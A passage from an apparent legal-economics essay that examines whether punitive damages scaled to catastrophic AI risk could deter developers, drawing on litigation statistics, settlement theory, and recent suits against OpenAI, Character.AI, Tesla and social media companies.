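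| End conversations about suicide methods | 60% | 0.1% | 0.002 |
| Finish the tests for catastrophic dangers | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| Test everything for three more months | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Repair safeguards that weaken in long conversations | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |

The second row gives an absurd result. Elasticity divides by the fall in the plaintiff's risk, and the tests for catastrophic dangers would have done almost nothing for the plaintiff, so their elasticity is enormous. A precaution that barely helps the victim can therefore make the plaintiff's harm look very closely tied to catastrophic risk.

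The ordinary rule on causation removes most of this problem. A plaintiff must normally show that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented the injury, which means cutting the plaintiff's risk by more than half. Only the first and last rows meet this standard. The rule also caps the elasticity of any testing reform. If longer testing would have cut the uninsurable risk by 20%, its elasticity must be below 0.4. With a minimum elasticity of 0.5, the families could rely on the shortened tests only if longer testing would have cut the uninsurable risk by more than a quarter.

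The effect of a technical flaw is also easier to measure than the effect of a launch date. Experts can repair a copy of the model and see how its answers about weapons and suicide change. Nobody can test what would have happened if OpenAI had postponed its spring 2024 launch, because the effect of extra testing depends on what the testers would have found and whether Altman would have listened.

Evidence that OpenAI hurried its tests still helps the families under existing law. A knowing decision by Altman could satisfy California's managing-agent rule and support ordinary punitive damages. Such an award would punish OpenAI for endangering its users, and the company could respond by adding mental-health tests and hurrying the others as before.

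A state can challenge the habit more directly, because it can sue over a company's conduct across several models and years. Iowa's count on agent testing, alongside its claims about children, comes closest. Iowa would rely on civil penalties and a court order that could change how OpenAI tests everything, but neither depends on the size of the catastrophe that OpenAI risked.

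## How many suits reach judgment

Researchers have measured how many injured Americans sue, how many suits settle, and how often plaintiffs who win at trial receive punitive damages. Almost none of this work concerns AI, and the studies cover different people, courts and decades. The table traces 1,000 injuries through these stages. Its last column multiplies rates from these different samples, so the results are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

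| Stage | Rate | Source of the rate | Left of 1,000 injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers a claim | 19% of injured people | National survey, 1989 | 190 |
| Consults a lawyer | About 4% of injured people | Same survey | 40 |
| Sues | About 2% of injured people | Same survey | 20 |
| Settles the suit | 87% of tort suits | One federal district, 2001–02 | 17 of the 20 |
| Goes to trial | 4% of tort suits | State courts, 2005 | 0.8 |
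| Wins at trial | 52% of tort trials | Same state courts | 0.4 |
| Receives punitive damages | 3% of winning plaintiffs | Same state courts | 0.01 |

On these figures, about one injury in 80,000 leads to punitive damages. The last three rates come from one government survey, so multiplying only those three is safer, and it gives roughly one punitive award for every 1,600 tort suits.

### Victims who never sue

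In 1989 the research institute RAND asked Americans about accidents they had suffered in the previous year. *Accidental Injury Compensation in the United States* (Hensler, Marquis and colleagues, 1991) reported that only 19% of the injured considered a liability claim. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *David Engel on the Myth Of the Litigious Society*, the law professor David Engel says that about 90% took no action, 4% consulted a lawyer and 2% sued.

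RAND later repeated the survey for about 3,000 people with significant injuries or illnesses in 2017. According to a 2025 review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, 26% blamed someone else, 7% sought compensation and about 2% sued. Lawyers turned away 53% of the people who approached them, more than double the share in the first survey, usually because the money they were likely to recover would not justify the cost.

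These rates probably understate how often families sue over chatbot deaths. Hensler (2012) explains in *RAND Survey of Compensation for Accidental Injuries in the United States* that the first survey left out fatal injuries and those that put people in institutions. In the second survey, 93% of those who blamed someone for an "extremely serious" injury sought compensation. A parent who finds months of conversations with a chatbot about suicide on a dead child's phone has suffered a severe loss and can blame a company for it.

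Other AI injuries may produce fewer suits than the surveys suggest. Engel says many people never learn what hurt them, and others blame themselves. Someone who took the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice might never learn that the dose caused the injury, or might blame themselves for it.

RAND surveyed individuals, so its figures do not measure how often companies sue after an AI agent breaks into their systems. In one case, Hugging Face decided not to sue, which may be typical of firms that do business with AI developers.

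### Suits that settle or go to arbitration

*What is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?* (Eisenberg and Lanvers, 2009) estimated that 67% of suits settled across two federal districts, in Pennsylvania and Georgia, based on about 3,300 cases from 2001 and 2002. Lawyers often say the rate is more than 90%. Tort suits settled most often, at 87% in the Pennsylvania district. *Let's Stop Spreading Rumors About Settlement and Litigation* (Barkai and Kent) found that 88% of tort suits settled in Hawaii's state courts, using records from 1996 and 2007.

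Both studies are old, but their results agree. They count only filed suits, and Shavell (2026) points out that parties regularly settle before filing, so the true share of disputes that settle may be higher. An AI company could pay a victim for silence before any suit is filed, and no court record would exist.

In the remaining suits, the plaintiff gives up, a judge dismisses the claim, an arbitrator takes it over, or the court holds a trial. No reliable figure exists for how many AI injury claims go to arbitration, because the proceedings are private and an arbitration clause in the terms of use can deter a customer from suing at all. In September 2025 a mother told a US Senate committee that Character.AI had tried to force her family into arbitration, where the company said its liability was limited to $100.

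### Whether "vanishingly few" suits reach trial

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball argues that most tort suits end in dismissal or settlement and that "vanishingly few proceed to trial". This is part of his case against relying on courts. He wants AI developers to be able to accept oversight by private bodies in exchange for protection from suits over their customers' misuse.

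He is right about federal courts. In the year to 30 September 2025, 407,379 federal civil cases ended and 1,681 of them, or 0.4%, reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*. A federal suit over a chatbot death would probably fall under "other personal injury" between citizens of different states, where 115 of 162,125 cases reached trial, or 0.07%. That category probably includes thousands of similar suits that courts closed in bulk. The trial rate was 0.6% for all other civil cases and 0.7% for car-accident suits between citizens of different states.

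State courts hear most tort suits, and their trial rate was higher. *Tort Bench and Jury Trials in State Courts, 2005*, a Bureau of Justice Statistics report (Cohen 2009), estimated that about 4% of tort cases ended in a trial, which is few but not vanishingly few. The rate may have fallen since, because trials were already becoming rarer. The number of civil trials in the 75 most populous counties more than halved between 1992 and 2005, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *Civil Bench and Jury Trials in State Courts, 2005*.

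Ball concludes that courts almost never establish the facts of an injury or set precedents to guide other courts. *The Visible Trial*, a law review article, gives a reason to doubt this, arguing that judges decide a great deal through pretrial rulings, which counts of trials leave out. In AI litigation, for example, the 2025 ruling in Garcia's suit shaped later complaints although no jury heard her case, and the order to release the Tumbler Ridge chats will put evidence on the record before anyone has set a trial date.

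Still, Ball's point is a serious problem for Weil. Pretrial rulings do not set the amount of punitive damages, and a trial would normally be the first public test of N, the expected uninsurable harm.

### Winning, and winning punitive damages

Plaintiffs won 52% of the tort trials in Cohen's survey, but car accident cases, which made up more than half of the trials, raised the average. In product liability trials that did not involve asbestos, plaintiffs won only 20%. Plaintiffs in federal court won 34% of product liability trials in 2002 and 2003 (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2005). Most chatbot suits include product liability claims, so these lower rates are the better comparison.

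Courts awarded punitive damages in 254 of the 8,763 tort trials that plaintiffs won in 2005, or 3%. The median award was $55,000, and 17% were for $1 million or more. But the 8,763 trials include thousands won by drivers who never asked for punitive damages. Eisenberg, Heise and colleagues found that plaintiffs had requested them in about 10% of the trials they won.

The rate is much higher among plaintiffs who sought punitive damages. Cohen and Harbacek (2011), in *Punitive Damage Awards in State Courts, 2005*, report that 23% of winning tort plaintiffs who sought them received them. Among individuals suing businesses, in tort and contract cases combined, the figure was 33%. The families suing AI companies nearly always seek punitive damages, so 23% to 33% is a better guide for them than 3%.

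In 76% of the trials that awarded both punitive and compensatory damages, the punitive award was at most three times the compensatory award, and it was more than ten times in only 8%. The 200 to 1 ratio in Weil's clinical trial would be far outside the usual range.

Plaintiffs may also lose some or all of an award after trial. Litigants filed motions after 47% of the trials with punitive damages and appeals after 29%, compared with 30% and 17% for all the trials that plaintiffs won. The survey does not show how many awards shrank as a result.

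The largest awards are especially vulnerable to reduction. In 2019 a California jury awarded a couple $55 million in compensation and $2 billion in punitive damages against Monsanto over its weedkiller Roundup. The punitive award matched the amount Weil's formula produces for the clinical trial, but it was only 36 times the compensation. The trial judge cut the punitive damages by about 97%, to $69 million, and the total to about $87 million. An appeals court upheld the reduced award.

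### Benavides v. Tesla

In one recent verdict, a jury punished the maker of an automated system for a death. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver, George McGee, reached for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. As bystanders, they had no contract with Tesla, so the company could not require arbitration.

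On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami set the plaintiffs' compensation at $129 million and held Tesla one-third responsible, which made its share about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had reportedly turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. An expert helped the plaintiffs' case by recovering crash data that Tesla had said it could not find. Plaintiffs suing AI developers may need similar help with logs that only the developer holds.

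Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It also argued that a pretrial agreement limited punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, or about $128 million. The plaintiffs said the limit was three times the full $129 million in compensation, which would leave the $200 million punitive award intact. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal, and no appeal ruling appears to be public as of early December 2026, more than seven years after the crash.

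The Miami verdict against Tesla was the exception among suits over Autopilot. Tesla won two jury trials in California in 2023. In April 2024, just before trial, it settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in a 2018 crash. In September 2025, weeks after losing in Miami, it settled at least two more suits over 2019 crashes in California.

The punitive award was about 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation, which is within the constitutional limit. The jury was punishing Tesla for how it designed and marketed Autopilot, and nobody asked the jurors to consider any larger danger.

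### The social media trials

Suits accusing social media companies of addicting children are closer to the chatbot cases because the plaintiffs blame the design of an online product for psychological harm. California has coordinated well over a thousand of these suits before one judge in Los Angeles. A 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. brought the first to be tried. Snap and TikTok settled with her beforehand, while Meta and Google's YouTube went to trial.

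On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it owed by Meta. It also found that they had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, the test the Raines must meet to win punitive damages from OpenAI. Punitive damages were another $3 million, of which Meta owed $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a company of its size. Both companies disputed the verdict.

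The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a suit brought by the state. These were civil penalties for misleading consumers, not punitive damages, and the state did not need to tie them to particular children's injuries. Stan gives the same figure for social media verdicts in an account of the legal strategy now moving to AI. In August 2026 Meta reached what Bernard and Hendrix call a landmark settlement with state attorneys general.

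Juries have therefore been willing to find malice in software design. The size of K.G.M.'s award matters more to Weil. The jury found the worst kind of corporate conduct and awarded punitive damages equal to the compensation, without hearing any evidence about catastrophe-scale harm.

### The count for generative AI

As of early December 2026, no injury suit against the developer of a generative AI model (one that produces text, images or software) appears to have reached a jury verdict. The table gives approximate numbers of private suits for damages. It leaves out the ten suits by US states and suits by advocacy groups.

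| Subject of the suits | Pending | Settled | Dismissed on the merits | Tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and suicide, delusion, or killings by deluded users | About 30 | None known | None known | 0 |
| ChatGPT and the shootings in Tumbler Ridge and Florida | About 40 | None known | None known | 0 |
| Character.AI and harm to young users | Not known | At least 5 | None known | 0 |
| Break-ins by AI agents | None known | None known | None known | 0 |

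The first figure adds later suits to the roughly two dozen that lawyers described to the San Francisco court in July. Bernard and Hendrix counted 13 new complaints against OpenAI in one week of October, but only four were injury suits by individuals. Eight came from states, and one was a proposed class action over the collection of children's data. The count of pending suits could be out of date within weeks.

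At the general rates, about three of these 70 or so pending suits (4%) would go to trial. If plaintiffs won 20% of those trials and a third of the winners received punitive damages, the expected number of punitive awards would be about 0.2. The federal rates, with 0.4% of suits reaching trial and plaintiffs winning 34%, give about 0.03. Both estimates combine figures from different kinds of cases, most of them 20 years old. They also assume that each suit proceeds independently, which is false for suits that share a judge, a defendant and much of their evidence.

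One generative AI suit has ended in a judgment, but it concerned reputation, not physical or psychological injury. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The journalist had quickly realised the claim was false, and Walters conceded he had suffered no actual damages.

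### Why tried cases are unusual

A jury's verdict in one of these suits would be a poor guide to the rest, because the cases that parties take to trial differ from those they settle. George Priest and Benjamin Klein set out the classic explanation in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Suppose that:

- **J** is the amount the plaintiff would win at trial.
- **Pp** is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance of winning.
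- **Pd** is the defendant's estimate of the same chance.
- **Cp** and **Cd** are what each side would spend on a trial.

The plaintiff should accept any offer above Pp × J − Cp, and the defendant should pay anything up to Pd × J + Cd. They can find a sum that suits both unless

(Pp − Pd) × J > Cp + Cd

A case therefore goes to trial only if the two sides disagree about the odds by enough to outweigh the cost of fighting. If the evidence plainly favours one side, they will tend to agree about who would win and settle for a sum that reflects it. That leaves the close cases for trial, and Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of them whatever the legal standard, provided both sides had the same amount at stake.

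An AI company and the people suing it rarely have the same amount at stake. Suppose they did, and a family could win $20 million in a trial that would cost each side $2 million. If the family puts its chance of winning at 60%, it should accept anything above $10 million. If the company puts the family's chance at 40%, it should pay up to $10 million, so the two sides can just about agree.

But a defeat could also encourage other plaintiffs and make their suits more expensive to settle. If that would cost the company another $100 million, it should pay up to 0.4 × $120 million + $2 million, or $50 million, to settle. It would refuse the family's $10 million offer only if it thought the chance of losing was below about 7%. A company in this position therefore settles unless it is confident of winning.

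That would help explain why plaintiffs win so few product liability trials. It also means the suits with the best evidence of malice, such as a message in which an executive dismisses a warning, are among the least likely to reach a jury. Tesla's record only partly fits the theory. It won its first two trials and settled other cases, but it also rejected a $60 million settlement offer in a case that then cost it $243 million. Companies can misjudge their chances, and some of the most important verdicts result from those mistakes.

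Catastrophe-scaled punitive damages would make J enormous. If a plaintiff thought there was a 5% chance of receiving $2 billion and the company thought there was a 1% chance, their expectations would differ by $80 million. Saving a few million dollars in legal costs would no longer be enough to make them settle. Small disagreements about an untested rule could therefore produce more trials.

Priest and Klein's simple model leaves out risk aversion, which instead pushes both sides toward settlement. A family with a 95% chance of winning nothing would probably accept a guaranteed $20 million. The company's directors might gladly pay that much to remove even a 1% chance of a ruinous award.

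### Test trials

In a coordinated proceeding, the judge usually picks a few cases, known as bellwethers, to try first so that both sides can see how juries respond before negotiating over the rest. Any particular family is less likely to get a trial, because most cases wait. But at least one verdict should be more likely, because plaintiffs' lawyers can share the cost of experts and documents across dozens of suits, and a defendant that settles one test case will usually face another.

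If six test cases each have a 70% chance of settling before a verdict, the chance of at least one verdict would be 88% (1 − 0.7⁶) if the outcomes were independent, but a company that wants to avoid a jury can settle all six. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' suits together. Snap and TikTok settled before the first social media trial, but Meta and Google did not, and that one verdict established that a jury could find malice.

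Whether OpenAI settles or goes to trial will depend partly on what documents emerge before the first trial date. It has publicly defended its conduct and contested the suits so far, so a test trial is plausible. But a trial may become less attractive to the company once a judge has ruled that a jury can consider punitive damages, because settling would avoid a public finding of malice.

The social media suits took about three years from coordination to the first verdict. At the same pace, the ChatGPT proceeding that began in 2026 would produce its first verdict in about 2029, and appeals could add years. Judges can move faster, and some plaintiffs may ask for priority because of their age or health.

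Any such verdict would also come from a case poorly suited to Weil's purposes, because most of the San Francisco suits have little to do with uninsurable risk. A judge can't schedule a test trial over a break-in by an AI agent until a victim sues for damages.

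## What settlement and rare judgments do to deterrence

An AI company that settles every suit may never face a punitive award, but the chance of one still raises what it pays, because its lawyers base settlement offers on what a jury might do. How much this deters the company depends on how large that chance is and how much the company could pay if it lost.

### Punitive damages inside a settlement

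Suppose a family has lost $10 million and has a 40% chance of proving an AI company liable. A trial would cost each side $2 million. In Priest and Klein's model, the family should accept anything above $2 million, and the company should be willing to pay up to $6 million.

A punitive claim raises both ends of this range. The table is based on the assumption that a jury finding the company liable would add ordinary punitive damages one time in four and catastrophe-scaled punitive damages one time in twenty.

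| Punitive claim | Chance of the award | Least the family should accept | Most the company should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $2 million | $6 million |
| Ordinary, $30 million | 10% | $5 million | $9 million |
| Catastrophe-scaled, $2 billion | 2% | $42 million | $46 million |
| Catastrophe-scaled, $80 billion, of which the company can pay $10 billion | 2% | $202 million | $206 million |

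In the third row, about $40 million of the settlement is for a catastrophe that never happened and that no jury heard evidence about. In the fourth, a $20 billion claim would settle for the same amount, because the family can't collect more than $10 billion either way.

A claim that could bankrupt the company can also cost its shareholders more than the family could collect. Suppose the company is worth $50 billion as a working business but only $10 billion in bankruptcy, after its staff and customers have left. The least the family should accept in a settlement stays at $202 million. But the shareholders would lose all $50 billion, so they should be willing to pay up to about $1 billion to remove a 2% chance of that. The family's lawyers can therefore bargain for up to about $800 million above the family's minimum.

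Cigarette makers faced this kind of pressure in the 1990s, when more than 40 states sued them. According to The Texas Lawbook, analysts predicted that the Texas suit alone would bankrupt them, and Wall Street pressed them to settle as their share prices fell. By the end of 1998 they had settled with every state, for more than $200 billion over 25 years.

The threat of the award puts pressure on the AI company only if its directors believe it. If they put the chance of the award at 0.1% instead of 2%, they would pay no more than $56 million to settle, and the family would refuse and go to trial.

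### Who pays, and under what name

California and Florida generally do not allow insurers to pay punitive damages for a policyholder's own misconduct. In *PPG Industries v. Transamerica* (1999), the California Supreme Court refused to make an insurer cover such an award even though the insurer had passed up chances to settle. But an insurer can pay a settlement that the parties describe as compensation.

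Plaintiffs' lawyers can use this difference. *Transforming Punishment into Compensation* (Baker 1998) found that personal injury lawyers in Florida used the threat of an uninsured punitive award to obtain more of the defendant's insurance money, which the insurer paid as compensation. In a later study in Connecticut, Baker examined the moral and practical barriers that keep lawyers from collecting "blood money", meaning money from an individual defendant's own pocket. Lawyers would presumably be less reluctant to take an AI company's own money.

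Weil puts the top of the insurance market at roughly $10 billion, but California law currently doesn't let a company use its insurance to pay a punitive award. A statute that created catastrophe-scaled punitive damages would have to let insurers cover them, or a plaintiff could collect no more than the company itself owned.

The label on a settlement payment also hides what the payment was for. Polsky and Markel (2010), writing about tax, warned that defendants who settle before trial can easily disguise punitive damages as compensation. A rival company that learned the total would still not know how much of it reflected the risk of a catastrophe.

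### Research on punitive claims and settlements

The economist Mitchell Polinsky argued in 1997 that uncertainty about punitive damages makes defendants settle more cases, and for more money. Punitive awards at trial could therefore be rare even if settlements included a lot of money for punitive damages. Researchers have had trouble testing this because courts record which cases settle but seldom for how much.

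According to *Punitive Damage Effects on Post-Loss Bargaining and Settlement* (Eckles, 2010), a 1998 article by the sociologist Thomas Koenig reports a Texas Department of Insurance study of claims that insurers closed between 1990 and 1993. The threat of punitive damages affected an average of 10.6% of those claims, and the punitive part averaged $126,190. *The Effects of Seeking Punitive Damages on the Processing of Tort Claims* (Eaton, Mustard and Talarico, 2004) cites the same article for its finding that insurance adjusters give punitive claims little weight in negotiations. These findings can both be true if most punitive claims are bluffs and a minority are serious.

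Eaton and his co-authors collected every tort case filed in nine Georgia courts between 1994 and 1997, more than 25,000 cases. Plaintiffs sought punitive damages in 14.7% of them. The researchers compared these cases with the rest, controlling for case type, party types, court and year. They separately analyzed the cases in which Georgia's $250,000 cap on punitive damages probably applied.

Asking for punitive damages made no significant difference to whether a case settled where the cap probably applied, but cases with a punitive claim were less likely to settle where it probably did not, the opposite of Polinsky's prediction. One of the researchers told a University of Georgia magazine that uncertainty over punitive damages seemed to keep the two sides from valuing a case in the same range. This fits the arithmetic of bargaining, because when the two sides disagree about the odds, larger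 stakes widen the gap between their valuations.

The uncapped group is the better comparison for Weil, since his proposed awards would have no cap. But it consisted largely of cases about defamation, defective products, and intentional wrongs such as assault, and it included no claim nearly as large as the awards he proposes. The study also had no data on settlement amounts, so it cannot show whether punitive claims made the settlements larger.

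Car insurance offers better evidence on amounts. Some states let policyholders sue an insurer in tort for handling a claim in bad faith, which can lead to punitive damages, while others allow only a contract claim. *Does the Threat of Insurer Liability for "Bad Faith" Affect Insurance Settlements?* (Asmat and Tennyson, 2014) compares payments for accidents between 1972 and 1997 across states, and before and after states changed their rules. Insurers paid more where policyholders could sue in tort, and they underpaid claims less often. The threat raised ordinary settlements that never reached a jury. However, insurers handle thousands of similar claims and can learn what juries do, while an AI company deciding whether to release a model has no such experience.

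A single verdict can also change how a company treats other claimants. After a Mississippi jury awarded one couple $2.5 million in punitive damages against State Farm over Hurricane Katrina damage, Eckles reports, the insurer soon settled a suit by more than 600 other policyholders, agreeing to pay them at least $50 million and to reopen about 35,000 claims. A federal appeals court threw out the couple's punitive award in 2008, after that deal, so State Farm never had to pay the award it had responded to.

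### What a settlement loses

If the company in the $2 billion example had gone to trial, both sides' experts would have testified about the chance of a catastrophe and how closely the injury was tied to it. The jury's figure would have been crude, but other companies could have compared it with their own estimates, and the next plaintiff could have built on the testimony. After a settlement, the next plaintiff has to hire experts and start again.

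A settlement also creates no precedent. Weil's proposal needs appeals courts to rule on whether punitive damages can cover a risk to people outside the case, and on how large they can be. A company that expects to lose on either question can settle before the court rules, while one that expects to win has reason to continue, so the first precedents may well favour defendants.

Settlement terms are often secret as well. Eaton and his co-authors lacked settlement amounts because parties need not disclose them and some agreements forbid it. OpenAI faces suits similar to those that families brought against Google and Character.AI over their children's use of the app, but it probably does not know what those two companies agreed to pay. Insurers and specialist plaintiffs' firms see the terms of many settlements and can pass on some of what they learn through premiums and demands, but a company's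 engineers cannot tell from a premium which fault to fix.

Publicity may matter more than any of this. Ramakrishnan cites studies finding that the reputational harm from a lawsuit deters companies more than the money they lose. Plaintiffs' investigations have also exposed dangerous products and helped bring about car recalls. How much a settlement weakens deterrence therefore depends on when it happens. The Raines' allegations about OpenAI's hurried testing became public the day they filed suit, while a company that pays before anyone files a complaint avoids that publicity.

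Weil's proposal to divert a portion of punitive damages into an AI safety fund might make settlements smaller. Several states already take a share of punitive awards. In Daughety and Reinganum's model (*Found Money?*, 2000), this makes settlements smaller and trials rarer, because both sides can gain by settling to avoid the state's share. If half of the $2 billion award went to a safety fund, the least the family would accept would fall from $42 million to $22 million, while the company would still pay up to $46 million. If they split the difference, the company would save $10 million and the fund would receive nothing. A legislature could require the fund's share from settlements too, but the parties would then have a reason to call the whole payment compensation.

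### When few cases end in payment

Polinsky and Shavell's rule for wrongdoers who often escape liability sets damages at the harm divided by the chance that they pay. Weil's formula recovers all of N, the uninsurable harm expected from the company's conduct, only if every victim collects. If only a share q of the expected cases ends in payment, the awards set for all the expected cases must total N divided by q for the company to pay N. With the clinical trial's N of $2 billion and a q of 2%, that total is $100 billion.

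A high settlement rate does not by itself reduce q. If a company settles fifty suits for 2% of the award each, it pays as much as if it had fought all fifty and lost one. But q is lower when some victims never sue or when suits would probably fail at trial. The 2% in the bargaining example assumed that everyone with a claim sued. If only half did, q would be 1%. For comparison, plaintiffs win about a fifth of product liability trials, and at most a third of winners who ask for punitive damages get them, so a plaintiff who asks for them at trial has at most about a 7% chance of getting them. The rate for a new kind of award would probably be lower at first.

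The other limit is K, the largest award a company could pay. Whatever N is, the company's expected payment cannot exceed q × K, which is $200 million if K is Weil's $10 billion and q is 2%. A one-in-a-million chance of human extinction amounts to $80 billion of expected harm, so the company's expected payment would be one four-hundredth of that. A developer whose model carried a one-in-400-million chance would have the same expected payment.

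The next table varies both numbers. Its results are simple multiplication and do not come from Weil. The first row uses a K of $100 million, about the most the Supreme Court's guidance on ratios would allow in a case with $10 million in compensation.

| Largest payable award (K) | q = 1% | q = 2% | q = 10% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | $2 million | $10 million | $50 million |
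| $10 billion | $100 million | $200 million | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $20 billion | $100 billion | $500 billion |

Only two entries reach $80 billion, and both require a company that could pay $1 trillion. The clinical trial's $2 billion is easier to reach. A company able to pay $100 billion would face the full charge even if q were 2%, while at the $10 billion limit q would have to be 20%. The scheme could therefore work reasonably well for moderate risks taken by very rich companies. Under the constitutional limit in the first row, it would charge almost nothing.

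More near misses would help, but each adds at most $200 million at the $10 billion limit, so recovering $80 billion would take 400 of them. Eight of those would each end in a $10 billion payment, and the company would have to survive the first seven to make the eighth.

Weil gave AXRP the example of a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The gamble is worth $50 billion to the company and imposes $80 billion in expected harm on everyone else. An expected payment of $200 million would not deter the company. At a q of 2%, the payable award would have to exceed $2.5 trillion for the company to expect a loss.

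Jurors would also find it hard to apply a multiplier. In *Determining Punitive Damages*, a review of the research, Robbennolt (2002) concludes that jurors respond sensibly to how badly a defendant behaved and how much harm it did, but have difficulty setting awards that produce the right amount of deterrence. Few would multiply $2 billion by fifty because other victims had not sued. A legislature could write a fixed multiplier into a statute, but it would have to guess q before there were any cases from which to estimate it.

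### Whether expecting a judgment is enough

Weil argues that punitive awards can deter companies even if courts rarely make them, as long as companies expect them. "You don't actually need them to happen," he told AXRP. In his ideal case, companies try so hard to avoid these awards that no court ever makes one. He was assuming that a legislature had already created the rule, and he wants it announced credibly before the first case in which it might apply. He said the approach also depends on a dangerous system being very likely to have a near miss before it causes a catastrophe.

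This is a good reply to the objection that no court has ever made such an award. A company can respond to a rule that nobody has yet enforced, just as drivers slow down near a speed camera that has never caught them. But that does not raise the limit of q × K, because a well-informed company's expectation already includes the chance that it will never pay. His condition also concerns the near miss, when the payment matters just as much. If a system had a 90% chance of a near miss and 2% of near misses ended in payment, the company's chance of paying would be 1.8%, and its expected payment would be at most $180 million.

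Suppose a state passed Weil's rule in December 2026 and an AI company's chief lawyer had to advise the directors on how seriously to take it. Recent cases would be the best available evidence. No generative AI developer has lost an injury suit before a jury. Google and Character.AI settled with several families, Hugging Face did not sue, and the social media jury that found malice awarded only $3 million in punitive damages. The lawyer could reasonably tell the directors that the company would probably settle any suit for a sum it could afford.

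Two things might make the lawyer more cautious. First, awards in the billions would attract lawyers who now turn away victims with small claims. Even a 2% chance of $10 billion is worth $200 million, twice the value of the computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to provide. Many more victims would then sue, and q would rise.

People also overestimate punitive damages. A jury awarded $2.7 million in punitive damages to a woman scalded by McDonald's coffee. The judge reduced the award and she settled for less than $600,000, as Robbennolt notes, but people remember the larger figure. If directors react to headlines the same way, one enormous verdict could frighten them more than its size and likelihood justify. State Farm's response to the Mississippi jury suggests this can happen. But a company facing the first such verdict would have a strong reason to settle beforehand,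 leaving its rivals no headline to react to.

Companies respond to suits before any judgment. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters that November, before it settled with the families. This supports Weil's view that the expectation of liability changes behaviour. But both changes addressed the injuries alleged in the complaints, and neither would make a catastrophe less likely.

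### Lawyers as an alternative to safety

One of Trout's objections to Weil's proposal is that companies might find powerful legal teams a safer investment than safety. The limit on payable awards strengthens this objection. Suppose a company is running the $80 billion risk and can pay at most $10 billion, so that its expected payment is $200 million. If its engineers halve the risk to $40 billion, the expected payment stays the same, and they would have to remove more than 99.7% of the risk before it fell at all. If its lawyers instead halve q, by winning more motions or persuading more victims to accept small settlements, the expected payment falls to $100 million.

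Below the limit, the two investments are more evenly matched. Suppose N is $100 million and a statute sets the multiplier at 50. The award is then $5 billion, which the company can pay, and at a q of 2% its expected payment is $100 million. Halving either N or q saves $50 million. The multiplier would offset the savings from better lawyers only if the court raised it for companies that had them, which judges are unlikely to try.

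Safety spending can also strengthen a company's legal defence. Present law usually requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, so good records of careful testing are among the best defences a company can have. Under Weil's rule, the company's lawyers would argue about the size of N, and honest test results showing a small risk would help them. The danger is greatest for a company whose risk is so large that no realistic improvement would bring its payment below the limit.

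Weil would add compulsory liability insurance, which might restrain such a company. Trout has since joined an AI insurance company and, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), is more optimistic about insurers than about punitive damages. But Trout also gives examples of insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Trout recommends that a specialised insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders, cover a few leading developers against catastrophes, but concludes that such an insurer is unlikely to form without a government mandate.

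An insurer that covered only lawsuits over near misses would face the same limit. If it expected to pay $10 billion in 2% of cases, it would charge about $200 million plus its own costs. Trout's earlier proposal, a government fee on each large training run, avoids the problem because every developer pays, so q is 100%. A company able to pay $10 billion could owe all of it, fifty times the expected punitive damages. Its lawyers would then presumably challenge the expert survey that the risk estimates come from.
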